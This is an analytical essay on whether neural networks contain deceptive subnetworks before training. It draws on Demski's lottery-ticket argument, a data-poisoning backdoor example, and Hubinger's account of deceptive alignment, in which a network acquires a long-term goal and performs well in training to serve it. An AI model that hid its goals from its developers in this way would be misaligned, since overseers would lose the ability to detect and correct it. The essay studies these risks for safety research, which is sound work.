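Demski (2021), in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, argues that some versions of the lottery ticket hypothesis do imply that a network contains deceptive circuits before training. Call the actual training procedure T. Another procedure, T′, could produce the same behavior on all of T's training inputs but harmful behavior on certain other inputs. Researchers have planted such "backdoors" by poisoning training data. For example, T might use ordinary pictures of digits, while T′ would add pictures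 that have a small white square in one corner and are all labeled 7.

If training works by finding a ticket already in the network, the ticket that training on T′ would find must also be there when the network trains on T. It fits T perfectly, so no example in T is evidence against it. Training on T might therefore produce the same backdoor.

Demski first thought of this as an argument against one form of the lottery ticket hypothesis, because the conclusion seemed silly, but later became less sure. The argument matters for safety methods that try to keep a network in a region of good behavior. These methods require showing that the network starts in that region and that each training step keeps it there. Demski notes that most proposals concentrate on the training steps and seem to assume that random weights, at least, aren't deceptive. That assumption is false if deceptive tickets exist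 from the start.

Kokotajlo suggested two answers to this concern. The first is that deceptive tickets might be present but outnumbered by benign ones, so that the network as a whole behaves well. Demski accepted this as a possible answer if there are enough benign tickets for the method in question. The second is that the ticket might be innocent at the start, and T′ might then make it deceptive. Kokotajlo compared this to brainwashing someone to become violent on hearing a code word. The person already exists, but won't attack anyone without the brainwashing. Demski agreed that this fits the original lottery ticket hypothesis, where tickets still have to be trained, and would remove the concern. It fits less well with tickets in the tangent space, which are complete functions.

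In a third reply, Adam Shimi questioned whether a little deception at the start would do any harm. He argued that lying helps only if done fairly well, so a weak tendency to deceive might not lower the loss, and training could easily remove it. Demski agreed that this depends on the training method, but still thought anyone proposing such a method should address the question.

In another discussion of the idea, one participant reasoned that if training discards the tickets that don't fit and picks at random from the rest, it is more likely to pick a deceptive one, because those are probably more common. Someone else said that a rock "contains" deceptive agents in the same sense, since one can interpret its atoms as a giant mixture of computations and find an agent among them.

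The remark about the rock is apt because, for both a rock and a random network, most of the information specifying the agent comes from the interpretation. A large random network contains a deceptive subnetwork only in the sense of the existence theorems, where the mask supplies most of that information. Unlike a rock, however, a network can be trained, and gradient descent could turn a possible agent into an actual one by changing the weights. Whether it would do so depends on how training works, which the four readings disagree about.

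### If the network holds separate candidates

Christiano's worry applies fairly directly on the separate-candidates reading, where the important quantity is the malign candidates' share of the weight. Suppose an honest program H and a malign program M make identical forecasts throughout training, so the odds between them never change. M's share stays at 1/33, or 3%, if M is five bits longer than H, and at 97% if it is five bits shorter.

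Now suppose M finally mispredicts, assigning 1% probability to an event that H assigns 90%. The table shows the mixture's forecast before the event and M's share of the weight after it.

| Malign share before | Mixture's forecast of the event | Malign share after |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 87% | 0.03% |
| 97% | 3.7% | 26% |

In the first case, the honest program has much more weight in the mixture than the malign one, so the malign candidate's presence does little harm. In the second, the mixture corrects itself quickly, but someone may already have acted on a terrible forecast. Kokotajlo's first objection amounts to the hope that real networks resemble the first case.

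On this reading, if candidates kept their own outputs, engineers could also treat disagreement between them on an unusual input as a warning sign. Further training could remove a malign candidate only if it mispredicted some of the training examples, and a well-informed agent would avoid such errors.

But the trained networks that researchers have studied contained only a few strategies, and each strategy's influence also depended on the size of its weights and how quickly it formed. A malign strategy that produced large outputs with small weights could have more influence than the accuracy of its forecasts justified. One that formed slowly might never develop at all, even though a Bayesian mixture would have included it from the beginning.

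### If the surplus weights are redundant

If the surplus weights only let the network represent the same function in many ways, a trained network need not also contain a competing malign hypothesis. Pruning it would remove copies and idle units, not a hidden agent. But the one function it computes could itself be malign.

Volume still affects which function training picks, because functions that fix fewer bits of the weights take up a larger share of all weight settings. If training picks one function in proportion to volume, a 3% malign share means a 3% chance that the whole network is malign and a 97% chance that none of it is. Unlike a mixture, a malign network would have no honest majority inside it to outvote the agent. Training five networks independently and following the majority would leave malign networks in control about once in 3,900 attempts, but 68% of the time if malign functions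 had 60% of the volume.

*Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?* separates this counting question from the question of what gradient descent finds. The first step is to estimate how likely a randomly chosen model would be to deceive, given that it optimizes perfectly for the training objective. The second is to consider whether training differs from a random choice. Both steps are hard, and the first estimate depends on how many hidden goals would lead to good behavior in training. Suppose an aligned function fixes 1,000 bits and each deceptive one fixes 1,010, because it also has to work out how to behave in training. Each deceptive function is then 1/1,024 as likely as the aligned one. If about a million hidden goals (2²⁰) would lead to good behavior in training, deceptive functions are together 1,024 times as likely as the aligned one. If only 32 would, they are together 1/32 as likely.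 Nobody has measured these quantities for anything like a real agent.

Hubinger distinguishes between low and high path dependence in training. If path dependence is low, training runs end at essentially the same function regardless of what happens along the way, and that function depends on the data and a general preference for simple solutions. As evidence for this, Hubinger cites grokking and Mingard and colleagues' work on random sampling. If path dependence is high, what happens during training determines the final function. For instance, copies of BERT fine-tuned on the same data can generalize very differently. Hubinger leans slightly towards low path dependence but considers both possible, along with anything in between.

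The redundancy reading best fits low path dependence, where every training run ends in the same place. In that case, Hubinger expects the preference for simplicity to favor deception, because a deceptive network can have almost any simple goal, while an aligned one has to represent the intended goal correctly. A preference for fast computation would work against deception, since a deceptive network has to spend time scheming, but Hubinger doubts that strongly favoring speed would produce competitive systems. Early steering wouldn't help much under low path dependence, so developers would have to change the data, the network's design or whatever else determines which functions are simple.

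### If training is nearly linear

On the kernel reading, training can reach a malign function only if it already lies in the tangent space at the starting weights, because training builds no new internal computation. This rules out Kokotajlo's second way out, in which training turns an innocent function into an agent by developing its parts.

Being within reach is a weak condition, however. With enough features, some function in the tangent space matches the behavior of a malign agent on any finite list of inputs. What matters is whether training on T would go there, and the backdoor triggered by a white square shows why it might not. Let the network's output be

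f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

where x₁ describes the digit and x₂ is 1 if the picture has a white square in the corner and 0 otherwise. Suppose the backdoor requires w₂ = −2. Every picture in T has x₂ = 0, so w₂ has no effect on the loss. The backdoor fits T perfectly, as Demski's argument requires. But the gradient for w₂ is also zero, so w₂ never moves. If starting weights are typically about 0.1 in size, it will stay near 0.1 or −0.1, and the chance that it happened to start at −2 is negligible.

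T neither rules out the deceptive ticket nor selects it, and a lazy network ends near its starting point rather than at a random solution. Because real features overlap, training on ordinary digits would change the response to the white square somewhat, but the direction of the change would depend on the kernel, not on any agent's plans.

This makes the kernel reading the most reassuring one for a network that starts from random weights, whose features are unlikely to include anything like planning. It is much less reassuring for fine-tuning, because a pretrained model may already have features that represent goals, plans and facts about how developers train models. A small, nearly linear adjustment could combine these features into something harmful without creating new ones. Large models do learn features during pretraining, so the reassuring case doesn't describe the models developers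 work with.

### If training builds new circuits

On the landscape reading, training can reach good solutions from random weights, but those weights contain no finished candidates, so training would have to construct an agent. Demski's base case, that the network starts without deception, then holds, and a method that keeps it that way at every step has a chance of working.

That doesn't make deception unlikely. In Hubinger's account of how it would arise under high path dependence, the network isn't deceptive at first. It learns rough stand-ins for the intended goal. In one experiment, for example, an agent that was supposed to collect a coin learned to run to the right, because the coin was always there. Meanwhile, the network learns more about the world, and eventually about its own training. At some point it has learned more about what the training rewards than its stand-in goals reflect,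 and it could perform better by using that information.

Hubinger describes three ways for this to end:

- Training perfects the stand-in goals before the network understands its situation, so deception would bring no further improvement. Hubinger thinks this order of events is very unlikely for complicated goals, because each refinement helps less than the one before.
- The network comes to act directly on its understanding of what the developers want. This takes a long series of corrections, since "what this person says" and "what this computer records" are slightly different targets.
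- The network acquires a long-term goal of its own and works out that doing well in training will serve it. Hubinger thinks this is the easiest change to make, because almost any long-term goal will do.

The argument depends heavily on the order in which a network learns things. If the network learned the intended goal early and its own situation late, the first outcome would become more likely. The argument also assumes that tasks will be hard enough to require a full understanding of both. Others reach very different conclusions about the overall risk. Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, puts the chance of deceptive alignment in transformative AI below 1% unless something special causes it.

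If the order matters, developers might be able to influence it. They could teach the intended goal before giving the network much information about its training, or check for long-term goals at intermediate stages, before the network has a reason to hide them. Timing mattered in two sets of experiments. In Gibson and colleagues' small transformers, slowing one circuit helped a competing circuit, and in larger image networks, the order of early examples affected which valley training reached.

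Networks in different loss basins can behave alike, and training that builds a solution step by step may still reach the same solution every time. Grokking networks, for example, build a circuit that wasn't there at the start, yet Hubinger cites them as evidence for *low* path dependence because they keep arriving at the same algorithm. If most training paths led to a deceptive agent, steering the first part of training would only delay it.
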